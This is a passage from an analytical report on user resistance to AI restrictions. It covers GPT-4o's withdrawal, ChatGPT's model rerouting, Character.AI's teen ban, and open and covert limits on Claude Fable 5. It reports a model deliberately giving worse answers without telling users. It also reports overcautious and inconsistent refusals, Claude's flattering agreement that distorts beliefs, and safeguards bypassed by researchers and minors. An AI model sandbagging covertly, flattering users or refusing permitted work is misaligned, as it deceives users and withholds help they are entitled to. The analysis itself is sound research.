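| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts with coercive wording were more than three times as likely as other posts to demand rights, but no more likely to express grief. Lai concludes that the forced loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a protest about rights. This pattern fits reactance, since users would have mourned GPT-4o however they lost it, but would have had less reason to talk about their rights if nobody had taken it away.

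The evidence for this is thin. The whole increase comes from 16 posts. Lai found that the explicit and coercive posts combined were 2.05 times as likely as the rest to contain rights language, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.42 to 2.97. For relational language the ratio was 1.12, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 1.96, so posts about a lost choice might also be considerably more likely to express grief. The phrase search also missed at least 84% of the posts that human readers thought mentioned a lost choice. Someone who writes that a company forced a change on her is already close to writing about her rights, so the two could appear together without one causing the other.

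Few of the posts were about moving to another company's chatbot. Lai suggests that many users thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they had no alternative to move to. But the posts may understate how many people switched, because those who left quietly would not have posted under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o.

Wu used a language model to sort a much larger set of 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Only about 8% were mainly about safety changes, including a new system that switched to a different model when conversations became emotional.

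### Emotional messages answered by another model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer before answering, whichever model the user had chosen. It gave the example of a user showing signs of acute distress. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the system more broadly in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said it might switch models whenever a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It would switch for one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the model if the user asked.

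Of these episodes, ChatGPT's rerouting of conversations to a different model comes closest to an AI system restricting adults for their own good. If a woman has chosen GPT-4o and writes that her mother has died, she can still talk about it, but a different model may answer. OpenAI (2025) says that mental health experts guided the routing, and that the routing helps ChatGPT calm conversations and direct people to crisis services.

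Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that many paying users were furious. They could not turn the routing off and often could not tell when it had happened. One wrote that adults deserve to choose their own model, and complained of "secret safety routers". OpenAI had announced the routing, but users who missed the announcement would learn of it only by noticing that the answers had changed. The complaints therefore mix anger at losing a choice with anger at the secrecy and at paying for one model but getting another.

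Few people in Yang's experiment noticed that an assistant had substituted a different letter, but people who had talked to GPT-4o for a year knew its style well. Secrecy can also lead users to suspect restrictions that may not exist. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, describes users of Character.AI and the companion app Replika who were often unsure whether the companies had changed anything. When replies became shorter or duller, they tended to blame a model update or stricter censorship.

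In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router from its free and $5 plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes this mainly to cost and to users' dislike of waiting minutes for an answer. The change also ended the special routing of messages from distressed users on those plans. OpenAI justified this by saying its new default model did better on safety tests. Subscribers to the more expensive plans, presumably including many of those who had complained, kept the router, so the reversal is not evidence that protest worked.

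### Character.AI and age checks

Character.AI lets people chat with millions of user-created characters. On 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, they could chat for two hours a day at first, and the limit would then be lowered further. According to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, minors could not opt out, but they could still make videos and stories with the characters.

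Character.AI's age limit protects the young users it restricts, but it also protects the company, which families had sued after teenagers attached to its chatbots suffered mental health crises or died by suicide. Child-safety advocates praised the limit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

Many teenagers were upset. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who used the app for comfort when friends and a therapist were unavailable. The company had consulted teenagers through a nonprofit, but only about how to announce the ban and give users time to download their chats. Its chief executive said the decision itself "wasn't a very hard" one. On Tyler's account of fair procedure, the company gave teenagers respect and notice but little voice.

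Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, examined 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as written by people aged 13 to 17. Some posters supported protecting minors but objected to an abrupt, total ban and to proving their age with a face scan. A two-hour limit might have satisfied them. The researchers could not check anyone's age, and people who post about their chatbots are probably more attached to them than most users are.

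Character.AI did not withdraw the ban before the deadline, but some minors seem to have got around it. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's age checks as weakly enforced, though its evidence is partly anecdotal.

Stricter age checks reach more minors but also affect more adults. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belonged to minors, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers receive protections meant for minors.

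OpenAI had also promised adults more freedom, including sexually explicit chat. It planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, moved the launch to early 2026, and in March postponed it with no new date (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. Reactance theory predicts little anger about this delay because users never had the option, unless a promise alone can make people feel that they already have it.

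### Open and hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two kinds of restriction, one open and one hidden. Under the open one, when software detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The restriction was meant to protect people other than the user by preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons.

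The hidden limit applied to requests about building the most advanced AI models. Anthropic had Fable 5 give deliberately worse answers to these requests without notifying the user. It had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, researchers found it within hours, and the outcry included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible.

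Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit affected only about 0.03% of traffic, yet it drew a fiercer reaction than the open filters. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the open filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and the hidden limit damaging. This is some of the best real-world evidence that people mind a restriction more when they discover it was hidden than when it was open.

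The two limits differed in other ways, though. The hidden one affected AI researchers, who are unusually good at finding and publicising such limits. Some also suspected Anthropic's motives, because it could keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere, and disclosing the limit could not resolve that objection. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction.

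### Complaints about mistakes

Anthropic expected the open filters to block many harmless requests. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that they stopped almost every biology question at launch because the company wanted to release the model for other uses while it refined the filters. In August it retrained the biology filter to allow more everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, and biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests.

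By that measure, the second filter would have let through about 85% of the biology questions that the first filter diverted. So most people whose questions the first filter diverted in June could have fully supported the aim of stopping biological weapons and still complained.

Cybersecurity filters became stricter for a time. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's new filter, built in response, stopped the bypass in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

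Inconsistency annoys people too. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude for help with a story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history. Claude refused, even after a long explanation, but wrote the scenario without objection when Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation. A user who gets both responses to the same request has reason to think the refusal was arbitrary, even if she supports safety rules. In a poll attached to the article, which received 168 votes, 36% of voters said Claude had become far too preachy and 39% reported no problems, but readers of an article criticising Claude are not typical users.

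ChatGPT's routing probably made many mistakes of the same kind, since OpenAI describes conversations that raise concerns such as psychosis or suicidal thinking as extremely rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations involves a real crisis, and that the router catches 90% of those but also diverts 2% of the rest. In a million conversations it would divert

- 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 that involve a crisis
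- 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980 that do not

About 96% of the people the routing diverted would not be in crisis, so their anger would be little evidence of how the 4% it is meant for felt. OpenAI could learn more by asking users some weeks after a crisis whether they were glad they had been switched.

### A visible minority

| Episode | Option lost | Were users told? | Could they opt out? | What they did | Did the company reverse course? |
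|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o withdrawal | Choosing GPT-4o | Yes, as it happened | Not at first | Public protest | Yes, then retired it six months later |
| ChatGPT routing | Having the chosen model answer emotional messages | In general, but not at each switch | No | Complaints | Partly, for other reasons |
| Character.AI age limit | Open-ended chat for minors | Yes, four weeks ahead | No | Complaints, some evasion | No |
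| Fable 5, open filters | The best model's answers on some topics | Yes, at each switch | Not in general | Complaints about errors | Narrowed the biology filter |
| Fable 5, hidden limit | Full help with building advanced AI | Only in a long document | No | Public outcry | Made it visible within about a day |

The companies made concessions fastest when paying customers or well-known researchers objected. Teenagers won no comparable concessions, but the lawsuits gave Character.AI a strong reason to keep its restrictions regardless of what teenagers said.

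Public posts can't show how common resistance was. The ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of the posts in Lai's study, and few people who were glad to lose GPT-4o would post under a hashtag about keeping it. Silence is also hard to interpret. The Decoder points out that most ChatGPT users do not know it has different models, so many could not have known they had lost anything. The companies could count how many users cancelled, returned less often or rephrased a blocked request, but they have published little of this data.

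### When people hand over control themselves

Some users rely on a chatbot for what to say to their partner, though they would protest if a company chose which model they used. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of dependence in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, an AI system read and rated the conversations.

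Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. They could rarely observe a user's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, as when a user might ask Claude to write every message in a courtship and send them unchanged. Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

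Most of these users had asked the chatbot to judge whether they were in the wrong or to script what they should say next, and they seldom pushed back against its answers.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted judgments that were not their own. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

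The low ratings partly result from the method, because Sharma and colleagues used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Users who regretted a message but never told Claude would not be counted. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. The ratings therefore don't establish that people object to losing control only once they see the harm, although that would be consistent with Kataria and colleagues' study, where participants punished only restrictions that had left them worse off.

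Handing over a decision also differs from losing an option. A user who asks Claude what to text her boyfriend can ignore the answer, so reactance theory doesn't predict that she would resist. The people in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experiment gave up money to keep choosing for themselves, but they had not sought someone to decide for them. The ratings suggest that people can be content to give up a good deal of control if they start the process and can stop it.

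This makes users' approval a poor guide for training a protective AI. When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it most often did so through flattering agreement, and most often about what other people think or feel. Suppose the bank customer asks a chatbot whether her fiancé is genuine. If it assures her that he loves her, she may give it a thumbs-up, then complain when the bank's AI blocks her payment to him. Training an AI on such reactions could discourage the response that protects her. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The model neither strongly favoured those replies nor reliably disfavoured them.
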